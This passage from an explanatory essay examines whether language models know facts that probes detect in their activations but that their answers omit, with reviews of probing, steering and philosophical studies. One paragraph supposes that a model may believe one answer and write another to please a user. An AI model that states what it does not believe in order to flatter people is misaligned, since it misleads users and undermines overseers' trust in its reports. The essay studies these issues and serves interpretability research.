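Fierro and colleagues attribute their five definitions of knowledge, in order, to Crispin Sartwell, Robert Nozick, Timothy Williamson, Linda Zagzebski and J. L. Austin. Sartwell did argue that knowledge is merely true belief, and Zagzebski did define it through intellectual virtue. The other three attributions are doubtful. Nozick is known for a rival to justified true belief, published in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). On his account, a belief has to track the truth, meaning that the person would hold it if it were true and would not if it were false. Fierro and colleagues describe Gettier's article as a challenge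 to Nozick's definition, but it appeared 18 years before that book. Williamson does think that knowledge can't be broken down into simpler parts, but he holds that people can know only what is true, and a "knowledge bank" could contain falsehoods. Austin compared saying "I know" to making a promise, and didn't define knowledge by its predictions.

The conditions can be useful whoever first proposed them, but Nozick's actual account would have made a good sixth. A model that always gives a country's most famous city as its capital would say "Rio" for Brazil whichever city was the capital, so its answers don't track the truth even when they are right. Information encoded in the model could track it better, because if Brazil had a different capital, the training texts would have named that city and the model's activations would probably be different. But Nozick also requires belief, and tracking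 the truth isn't enough to make information a belief.

Four of the five conditions depend on the model's confidence, and researchers have to decide whether to measure it from the model's answers or with a probe. If they use the answers, as Fierro and colleagues mostly do, a model that answers "Salvador" isn't confident of Rio, so the hidden answer fails those conditions.

On the true-belief definition, the hidden answer could count as knowledge, but only if researchers ignore what the model writes. If the probe result and the written answer are both signs of belief, the model believes both that the answer is Rio and that it is Salvador. The mismatch that makes the answer hidden therefore also makes the model's beliefs contradictory, which rules out knowledge.

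Justified true belief is easier to satisfy, because Fierro and colleagues let a training document that states the fact serve as the justification. Many philosophers would reply that this document justifies the researchers in trusting the answer but doesn't justify the model's belief, since the model can't cite it.

The virtue definition is hard to meet because it requires the model to have reached its belief by aiming at the truth. Training a model to predict text does not obviously give it that aim, and information that plays no part in any conclusion is hard to describe as the result of an intellectual act. The prediction definition also excludes unused information if a belief has to help the model make correct predictions. The formal version of that definition is looser because it mentions only further beliefs, which a probe might also find.

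The remaining option is the knowledge bank, where a fact counts as knowledge whether or not the model ever retrieves it. This is close to the encoding view. But Fierro and colleagues say nobody has identified such a store in a language model, and the trouble with knowledge neurons shows how hard that would be. They also consider defining the bank as whatever the model asserts, which would exclude hidden answers and count "Salvador" as knowledge.

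### What philosophers and computer scientists say

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 volunteers, recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts. About 53 were philosophers and 38 were computer scientists. They asked the volunteers to imagine that scientists had proved that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then to rate five statements about what it takes to know this, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" means a rating of 1 or 2.

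| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

So the definition most favourable to unused information was the least popular. The low ratings for prediction are harder to interpret because the survey described such knowledge as "useful". Fierro and colleagues suspect that some people took this to mean that all knowledge must serve a practical goal.

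When the survey asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% yes, a difference of about one person. The other respondents were undecided or found the question unclear. When asked whether models could have knowledge in theory, 33% of philosophers said no and 24% said yes, while 21% of computer scientists said no and 55% said yes. Many philosophers who withhold the word from current models therefore seem not to rule out applying it to any model. Only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, although that question also covered animals.

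Fierro and colleagues suggest that philosophers and computer scientists disagree about models because they prefer slightly different definitions of knowledge. This can't be the whole explanation, since both groups liked justified true belief and intellectual virtue best. The philosophers also reported understanding language models less well. Some respondents supported qualifying the word, with 44% of computer scientists and 33% of philosophers saying that knowledge should be defined differently for non-humans. But the survey was small, the answers are from 2024 or earlier, and it didn't cover information that a model has but fails to use.

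Fierro and colleagues illustrated the definitions by testing whether a small Llama 3 model knew that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs. But it also answered that mammals don't lay eggs, which implies that platypuses aren't mammals, so it didn't know under the true-belief definition. It did know under the justified-belief definition, because it could explain step by step which features of mammals platypuses have. It also knew under the prediction definition, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is right nearly all the time.

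The first verdict seems too harsh. A child who says that mammals don't lay eggs usually means that they generally don't, and can add that the platypus is an exception. By a strict test of consistency, most people would know very little. But the example shows that the same few answers can justify saying both that a model knows something and that it doesn't, which is a reason to state which definition of "know" one is using.

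### The case for taking representation seriously

Goldstein and Levinstein think sceptics underestimate what models do. A system trained to predict the next word can still represent the world, because doing so helps it predict. For example, it is easier to continue a physics textbook with some representation of the physics.

Their main example is a model that other researchers trained on Othello moves. Using probes on the model's activations, the researchers could identify whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they changed the activations to represent a different colour on a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The probes had therefore found something the model used, not just a trace of the moves.

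Shanahan stresses that a model trained on text has no access to the things the text is about. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that the connection can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and those texts shape the model. A barometer can represent a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading, since a fall in air pressure causes both.

They draw five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. A state should carry information, affect behaviour, take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and result from selection. They argue that language models have states that satisfy each condition. A state that holds unused information meets the first condition by definition, and it might mirror the structure of its subject. But it doesn't affect behaviour in the task at hand, so it can't take part in the reasoning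 there either. It may also fail the selection condition, because training adjusts a model's weights according to their effect on its predictions, and information that never affected a prediction could only be a by-product. The evidence that models represent the world thus offers little support for crediting them with facts that only a probe can find.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs, largely because the models' answers can change so much with the prompt. One possible explanation is that a model believes one thing and writes another, perhaps to please the user. That could account for some hidden answers. For example, a model might agree with a user who insists on Salvador while its activations favour Rio. It less easily explains why Gemma named BMW, since there is no obvious person that answer would have pleased.

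Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He sorts theories of what a state represents by whether they rely on information or on use, the first two of Harding's criteria. Neither seems to be enough alone, and he notes that philosophers increasingly combine them. A hidden answer that nothing in the model uses meets only the information criterion.

Chalmers also points out that a system can represent a statement without believing it, for example as a goal or a supposition. He would like researchers to build a "thought log" that records the attitude as well as the content, as in "Judge (credence 0.8): If I move Qf8, I will win." In the Brazilian case, the probe supplies the content, that Rio was the capital, but not the attitude. The model might judge this to be true, or it might only register that a textbook would say so. Only the judgment could be knowledge, but these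 attitudes differ mainly in what a system does with the content, so if it does nothing, there may be no way to tell them apart.

Chalmers also distinguishes beliefs that are active at the moment from beliefs that a person holds even while asleep. He suggests that a neural network's activations encode the first kind and its weights encode the second. People who say that a model knew the answer all along usually mean the second kind. But a probe reads activations, so its success is direct evidence only about the model's state while it processes one text.

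Chalmers proposes a broader category of attitudes that a system can have even if it has no mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70. Researchers could say that a model represents Rio as the right answer without claiming that it believes or knows this. But even that description would be wrong if the probe derived the answer from clues such as the city's fame.

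## Whether the probe finds the answer or works it out

When a probe scores Rio above Salvador, it may be detecting a distinction the model already makes between right and wrong answers, or it may be using clues such as each city's fame to make a good guess. The scores could look the same in both cases.

### Why the amount of information can't settle it

It's tempting to measure how much information the activations contain about the right answer. But a model computes its activations from the text it receives, and no computation can add information in the standard sense, which is the sense used in Harding's formula. If X is the text, h the activation and Y the label "right" or "wrong", then

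I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; X).

By the data processing inequality, a model's activations can't carry more information about the correct label than the text they are computed from. The question about Brazil followed by "Rio de Janeiro" has only one correct label, so the text already determines it. The activations can at best preserve that information, and so could a program that copied its input and contained no facts about Brazil.

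This measure ignores how hard the information is to extract. For example, 3,233 is the product of the primes 53 and 61 and of no other pair of primes, so the number contains all the information needed to find them. Finding them takes a few minutes with a pencil. If the two primes have hundreds of digits each, their product still determines them, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them on an ordinary computer. Encryption schemes such as RSA depend on this difficulty. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that an encrypted message carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, yet it is useless to an enemy who can't decrypt it.

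In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt borrows another pair of primes from Scott Aaronson. The first has the form 2^k − 1, and the second is the next prime after it. If k is 5, they are 31 and 37. If k is huge, the first is still easy to write out, but finding the second may mean testing one number after another for a very long time. Hewitt feels that he knows the first prime but not the second, although both descriptions pick out exactly one number. He wouldn't deny knowing the next even number, which takes hardly any work to find. He concludes that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict".

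Hewitt also imagines three boxes that take in very hard logic puzzles. The first prints the solution as ones and zeros. The second prints it in two nonsense words, "blep" and "fren", without revealing which means one. The third prints only a serial number, different for each puzzle. That number determines the solution, but someone who has it must still solve the puzzle. A probe needs to learn only which word means one to read the second box, and Hewitt thinks neural networks are often like that box.

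### Information that a simple reader can use

Xu and colleagues make "easier to predict" precise. They start by choosing a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor gives a probability to every possible label, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one. H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees the activation, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without seeing it. The usable information is the difference:

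I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

Suppose half of a set of statements are true. Without the activations, the best predictor gives each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. If the best linear probe always gives the correct label a probability of 80%, its loss is 0.32 bits, so the activations contain 0.68 bits of information usable by a linear probe. If the probe could be any function, usable information would be the same as ordinary mutual information. When the allowed probes are restricted, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does.

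A model can do the same for a statement that contains "not". Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the statement contains "not" and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the city is in the country mentioned and 0 otherwise. "Paris is in France" (0, 1) and "Paris is not in Australia" (1, 0) are true, while "Paris is not in France" (1, 1) and "Paris is in Australia" (0, 0) are false. The two numbers together determine whether each statement is true. But if the four kinds of statement are equally common, the best a linear probe can do is give each label a probability of 50%, so the usable information is zero. If a later layer adds a third number that is 1 only when exactly one of the others is 1, a linear probe can label every statement correctly, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

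In that example the model did the last step. A more flexible probe could have done that step itself, so it would have succeeded on the earlier layer too. This is why many researchers prefer linear probes. Belinkov describes an opposing argument by Pimentel and others for using the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of the total information. That is good advice for measuring the total, but the total doesn't show whether the probe found the answer or worked it out. Restricting the probe doesn't fully settle this either, since even a linear probe can add up several clues.

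### Whose procedure counts

Logicians had a similar problem long before language models. In their standard account, people know everything that follows from what they know, so anyone who has seen 3,233 and understands multiplication knows its prime factors. In 1994, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed an alternative called algorithmic knowledge. As *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* describes it, each agent has a procedure that takes a statement and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and the agent knows the statement only if the procedure returns "Yes". *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* uses "implicit" for what follows from an agent's information and "explicit" for what its procedure can compute. Someone who has only the product of two huge primes knows the primes implicitly but not explicitly.

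According to *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, Moses had tried a looser version in 1988, asking whether some procedure of a given class, such as one that runs reasonably fast, could compute the fact. Usable information is close to this version because it depends on whether any predictor in the family does well, even if the model doesn't contain that predictor. A successful probe may therefore show that a model knows something by the 1988 standard, but not by the 1994 standard, which depends on the model's own procedure rather than the researchers' probe. In the Brazilian case, the model's procedure produces "Salvador".

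It isn't obvious which procedure is the model's own. In the Volvo case, Gemma named BMW, but when asked to check both companies, it gave them the same high score. If checking is its procedure, that procedure returns "Yes" for both. Logicians call a procedure sound if it returns "Yes" only for statements that the agent knows in the standard sense, so Gemma's would not be sound.

Hewitt favors the looser standard, which doesn't require a network to use what a probe can extract. He reasons that engineers often build other systems on a network's activations and may never look at the network's own predictions. He accepts that, by this standard, a book has knowledge too.

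### What the activations add

If a system knows what it makes easier to predict, researchers have to ask what it makes it easier than. They can choose a baseline B, which is some simpler source of information, and train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activations together. Hewitt calls this conditional probing. The gain is

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h).

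To measure what a model's activations add to a baseline, researchers have to give the probe both at once. Hewitt gives the example of a four-word sentence in which "record" appears both as a noun and as a verb. A baseline that gives each word its most common part of speech gets 75% right. A hypothetical set of activations marks only the unusual use of "record", so alone it gets 25%. Subtracting the baseline's score from the activations' score suggests that the activations add nothing. But a probe with both gets all four words right, so the activations add 25 points.

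In the Brazilian case, the baseline could be each city's fame, measured by how often its name appears in newspapers. If fame alone picks the right city for 60% of countries, and fame plus the activations picks it for 85%, fame can't explain the extra 25 points, though some other clue might. In the Volvo case, the product's name includes the maker's name. Even a probe trained on other questions, like the one in *Inside-Out*, could therefore have ranked Volvo first by learning that companies often put their names on what they make. A baseline that records whether the question and answer share a word would test this.

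Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, also compares a probe with the best anyone could do. The floor is what simple inputs already predict, and the ceiling is what the full input can predict:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small models to combine the results of several studies, which requires them to infer how much the studies really differ. When he changed the kind of data, the share of variation that a probe could explain fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information to recover. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe therefore recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it.

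Garg also revisited four well-known claims: that models represent geography, the state of an Othello board, the truth of statements, and the demographics of their users. Some held up against a baseline computed from the text alone, but the text largely explained the results behind others.

### Probes that learn random labels

A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this using ELMo, an older language model. They trained probes to sort words into 45 parts of speech. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and trained the probes again to predict those categories. They reasoned that ELMo couldn't have learned the random categories, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's category. They call the difference between the two accuracies "selectivity".

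| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy. But the network with 1,000 hidden units could learn almost any labels for the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

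The method assumes that only the probe can solve the random task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its own probing method scored 74.48% on random categories, which made it look unselective, but other tests suggested it was selective. A probe that learned the categories by itself should be able to do so from any activations, but some activations may make words easier to tell apart.

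Belinkov notes that random labels suit properties of single words and are harder to apply to whole sentences. They also work poorly for factual questions. If researchers label answers at random, no probe can predict the labels of new questions, even if it is good at picking up on fame. Low accuracy on random labels therefore wouldn't show that a probe ignores fame.

A better control tests for the specific shortcut that researchers are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations, taken from a model's written reasoning, would restore a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only their position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes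 for the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so the probes had picked up more than position.

### Looking for truth without labels

Researchers can label only the statements whose truth they know, and a probe trained on their labels might learn what people believe instead of what is true. Collin Burns and others tried to avoid this with contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels for training. They paired each question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and trained a probe to give each version a probability, p(yes) and p(no). The probe had to minimise the sum of two penalties:

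consistency = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

If the probe gives the two versions of a statement probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.04. The first penalty is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from giving both versions 50%. Burns and others argued that few features of a model's activations other than knowledge would keep both penalties low.

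Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can bring both penalties to zero by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and the smaller one would always be 0, so both penalties would be zero even though the probe detects only whether the number of letters is even.

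The proof shows that such a probe would satisfy the conditions, but not that training would find it or that a linear probe could express it. So Farquhar and colleagues also gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Others didn't, even though the probes differed only in their random starting values.

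In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice on each review, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. With a model trained to follow instructions, this happened as clearly only when Alice was more emphatic. Such a probe detects a real feature of the activations, but that feature is whichever one stands out most. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that more sophisticated methods will also confuse what a model knows with what someone in the text believes.

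In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann also tried the method on simple statements and their negations. The probes satisfied the consistency conditions well but were right only 50 to 57% of the time. Probes trained with labels had already failed on negated statements. They still did poorly on negated science facts when their training data included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies.

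They suggest that such probes may detect "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed" instead of truth. Better data can rule out the first possibility. The second is harder to rule out, because researchers avoid controversial statements when they choose examples to label, and most uncontroversial truths are commonly believed.

### What happens to "not" inside the model

Later work suggests that the failure on negated statements came more from the probes and the layers they read than from a limit of the models. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of several models on affirmative sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", and tested it on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In a Llama model with 32 layers, the probes did almost perfectly on affirmative sentences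 from layer 4 onwards. But on negated sentences, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way did well on both.

A probe that detected only whether the city and country belong together, and ignored "not", would get an AUROC of 0. The early layers therefore resemble the activation with two numbers, and the middle layers resemble the one with the third number added. Since the probes were equally simple and trained on the same sentences, the improvement must come from the model. This is good evidence that the model rather than the probe combines "not" with the fact.

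The evidence is weaker for harder statements. Probes could read arithmetic and counting only in later layers, and they transferred less well as statements required more steps. Poulis and colleagues also found that telling the model to judge whether a statement is correct changes the direction that marks truth, and can help a probe transfer to other factual statements. So a probe may partly be reading work the model does because it was told to judge the statement.

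A model may have a general marker of truth even if a probe fails to transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on one type of truth transferred well to some datasets and badly to others. But a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them. The model must contain a direction that works for all these datasets, though it may not rely on that direction to mark truth.

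### Typos, translations and Yoda

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed statements in ways meant to preserve their content. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They also negated some statements and reversed the labels to match. They then trained new probes on the changed versions. An old probe that fails on reworded statements may simply have learned the wrong feature, but if a new probe fails too, the activations themselves may separate true from false less well.

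Haller and colleagues found that probes on ten models generally did worse as the wording became less like the models' training data. Negation had no effect on the more flexible of their two kinds of probe, which supports the view that the earlier failures came from the trained probes. Translation lowered scores considerably, even though the models predicted the translated statements at least as well as the originals. Scores fell about as quickly on questions that a model answered correctly in their usual form as on the full set. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to their training data.

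The probes can't explain the whole fall, because the models' own judgements also got worse. When the researchers asked a Llama model directly whether simple statements were true, its performance fell faster than the probes' did. This doesn't show that the knowledge is fragile. The model may have failed to understand the altered statements, just as someone who can't read a friend's handwriting may still know the answer to the question on the page. Garg's ceiling also applies here, since heavy typos and machine translation can destroy part of a statement's meaning, and Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes were unnatural. Comparing the models with people who read the same garbled statements would show how much of the fall comes from the text.

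### Probes against direct questions

If probes read answers that models fail to give, the probes should often be confidently right when the models are confidently wrong. In *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), Liu, Casper and colleagues looked for such cases in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared a linear probe with the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers, then combined the two in a weighted average. The table shows the accuracy for GPT-J.

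| Type of question | Direct question | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True-or-false claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe beat direct prompting in every comparison, but mostly because its confidence matched its accuracy better, not because it found hidden knowledge. The model was often sure of wrong answers that the probe was unsure about. Cases where the two confidently disagreed and the probe was right were common only for the true-or-false claims, where the probe also made many errors. Prompting did barely better than guessing on those claims, so the prompt may have failed. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably change that result.

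The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled examples, as in *Inside-Out*. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on science questions and 4.0 on true-or-false claims, but lost by 1.7 on the general questions. This shows that comparing a trained probe with a model that hasn't had such training exaggerates how much information only the probe can reach. It doesn't prove that the probe worked out the answers, since the training may have helped the model express information it already had.

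### When the reader is another language model

Some methods replace the probe with a second language model, which receives the activations and describes them in words. This makes the results easy to understand, but the second model contains many facts of its own, so its description may draw on those instead of the activations.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests two such methods, Patchscopes and LIT. In a common test, the target model processes a text about a country, such as the United States, and the reading model has to name the country's currency from the target's activations. With Llama as both target and reader, LIT was right 64% of the time on average and Patchscopes 38%. A Llama model given the original text instead of the activations also got 64%. The researchers could also reconstruct much of the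 text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction were about as accurate as LIT's on most tasks. So a reader can pass this test by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

Li and colleagues then taught target models about people who don't exist. When a person's attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by their name, LIT named the right country of origin 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes, its accuracy fell to 3%. When both the names and the attributes were made up, neither method gave any correct answers, although the target model had learned the facts.

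The opposite test is more damaging. Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the reading model and gave it activations from a target that had never seen them. A faithful reader would have found none of the facts, but LIT named the "correct" favourite food 45% of the time. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the reader had learned even those values from its own training. Such descriptions are therefore poor evidence of what a target model knows unless researchers can show that the reader didn't already know it.

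A linear probe is much less likely to have this problem, because it contains no facts about the world beyond what it learned in training. Li and colleagues trained one on some of the invented people and tested it on others, and they thought its information probably came from the activations. But its accuracy was only 18 to 38%, and with so few possible values, guessing could account for part of that.

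### Keeping the probe and changing the model

The experiments with invented people suggest a way to test whether a probe finds the answer in the model or computes it itself. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that Edith Sorley designed the lighthouse at Carrow Point, and another copy that Tom Hale did. They would train a single linear probe on facts that both copies share, then give both copies the same question with each name as a candidate answer.

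If the probe ranks Sorley first in one copy and Hale first in the other, and many other facts show the same pattern, the difference must come from the copies, because the text and the probe are identical. Fame or an overlap between the question and the answer could not explain it. If the probe ranks the same name first in both copies, it is probably relying on clues in the text. A third copy that has read nothing about the lighthouse would show which name the probe ranks first from those clues alone.

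Even a probe that passes might detect only that a name and a lighthouse often appear together. To check, researchers could give a fourth copy many articles explaining that people wrongly credit Sorley with the lighthouse and that Hale designed it. Both names would then appear beside the lighthouse equally often. If the probe still ranked Sorley first, it would be detecting an association. If it ranked Hale first, the model's activations would do more than link names, since they would separate what the articles assert from what they deny.

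## Whether changing the internal state changes the behaviour

If a probe passed the lighthouse test, it would have found information the model stores, but the later layers might still not use that information to compute an answer. Only an intervention can show whether they do.

### Removing what a probe can read

In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed erasing a property from a model's activations and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the part of every activation that the probe reads, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until linear probes did no better than guessing the most common label.

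Each removal takes a short calculation. In the earlier three-number example, the probe had the weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), and the question followed by "Rio de Janeiro" produced the activation h = (1.0, 0.2, 0.6). The altered activation is

new h = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w.

Here w · h is 2.1 and w · w is 5.25, so the researchers subtract 0.4 times each weight, which leaves (0.2, 0.6, 0.4) and a weighted sum of zero. The same operation also brings the weighted sum for "Salvador" to zero. Both answers get a score of −0.5, the probe's constant, so the probe can't distinguish them.

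Elazar and colleagues tested this on BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. Erasing a property from real activations takes many rounds of removal, and each round may delete other information too, so they compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. Erasing parts of speech harmed BERT's predictions much more than the random removals did. Erasing information about where phrases begin and end made almost no difference, although probes could decode it well. A probe's accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether BERT relied on a property. BERT may still use the phrase information, however, because the method removes only what linear probes can read, and later layers might recover the rest from more complicated patterns.

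Harding noted that the effect of removing information is harder to interpret when the model already answers wrongly. Researchers who suspect that the model holds the right answer therefore usually strengthen the information instead, to see whether the error disappears.

### Four attempts to correct missed emergencies

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried this on medical triage. They gave two models 400 short patient cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Physicians had classed 144 as hazardous and 256 as benign. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, flagged 65 of the hazardous cases, a sensitivity of 45.1%. A linear probe on the same model's activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call this difference a knowledge-action gap and tested four ways of closing it.

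The first method used a different model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts. For each case, the researchers picked 20 concepts associated with hazards and set their values. The second method used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of many features. The researchers found 3,695 features associated with hazards and fixed the top 20 at levels typical of hazards that Qwen had caught.

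The other two methods are nearly the same. The researchers averaged Qwen's activations over the hazards it had caught, subtracted the average over those it had missed, and added the resulting direction to the activations while the model ran. They called this "activation patching" at layer 22 and a "truthfulness separator vector" at layer 23, but both are steering in the sense used here.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost | Random control: corrected, lost |
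|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts set to zero (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85, 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79, 0 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | none reported |
| Steering at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none reported |
| Steering at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 of 79, 7 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not completed |

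The concept results look like noise. Basu and colleagues report that the best fixed setting turned the hazard concepts off, which should, if anything, make a model less likely to notice a hazard. Random concepts did about as well. Steerling had originally caught 47 of these 132 hazards, or 36%. If it had answered every case again with a 36% chance of catching each hazard, it would have corrected about 30 misses and lost about 30 catches. The random control corrected 26 and lost 29. Some of the changes may have nothing to do with the concepts, because the original answers came from random sampling and they mention switching to the most likely token only for the two steering methods on Qwen.

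In the autoencoder experiment, no answer changed category under any condition. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but the same result would appear if the edit was too weak or never took effect. A positive control, such as an edit large enough to change some answers, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Steering at layer 23 worked best, raising the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80. The direction of steering also seems to matter. At strength 5, the chosen direction produced a net gain of 10 cases, while a random direction produced a net loss of 6. But the researchers built the chosen direction by comparing caught hazards with missed ones, without using benign cases. Its cosine similarity to the direction that separates hazardous from benign cases was only 0.50, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The experiment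 therefore tested only indirectly whether Qwen uses the information that the probe detects.

The published results also leave out how many benign cases the steered model flagged. If steering made Qwen tell every patient to call a doctor, steering would correct all the missed hazards and lose none of the caught ones without helping the model act on any knowledge.

### The 53-point gap on a single scale

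Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's knowledge and its behaviour. They subtract the sensitivity of 0.451 from the AUROC of 0.982, but the two measure different things. A model that flags every case has a sensitivity of 1 and an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

Both can be expressed as an AUROC, which for a classifier with only yes-or-no outputs is the average of its sensitivity and its specificity (the share of benign cases it correctly doesn't flag). Qwen's specificity was 84.4%, so its answers have an AUROC of (0.451 + 0.844) / 2, or about 0.65. That reduces the gap to about 33 points. The paper doesn't include this calculation or those below on where the cases came from.

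Part of the remaining gap comes from how the researchers scored the answers. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". Basu and colleagues report that with a better program, Qwen's sensitivity rose to 72.9% and the number of missed hazards fell from 79 to 39. The original program's flaw could also bias the steering results. The researchers argue that it doesn't, because it affects answers with and without steering alike, but if steering merely changed "contact the patient's healthcare provider" to "call your doctor", the original program would count a correction even though the advice was the same.

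A physician wrote half of the cases for the study, and the other half were real messages from patient encounters. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases but only 68 of the 256 benign ones. A classifier that recognised only the source and called every physician-written case hazardous would correctly label 92% of the hazardous cases and 73% of the benign ones, for an AUROC of about 0.83. The paper breaks down Qwen's answers by source but not the probe's results.

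Even so, the source can't account for all of the probe's success. An AUROC of 0.982 means the probe put fewer than 700 of the 36,864 possible pairs of a hazardous and a benign case in the wrong order. The physician wrote both cases in 8,976 of those pairs. Even if all the mistakes were among these pairs, the probe would have ordered about 92% of the 8,976 correctly. Qwen's own answers score about 0.57 on the physician-written cases, so a substantial gap remains there, at least under the original marking.

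It is less clear that this gap is between knowledge and action. The probe already reached an AUROC of 0.96 at the earliest layer tested, where activations averaged over a whole text mostly reflect which words it contains. A simple classifier that counts words might do nearly as well. Researchers would have to compare the probe with such a classifier to show that Qwen had recognised the danger and not just processed alarming words.

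### Games with something to infer

Herrmann and Levinstein pointed out that it is often hard to say how a model's output should change if it uses a belief. Games make this easier, because the rules determine which action is best for a given belief. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested three models with 20 to 70 billion parameters on games where players must infer something they can't see.

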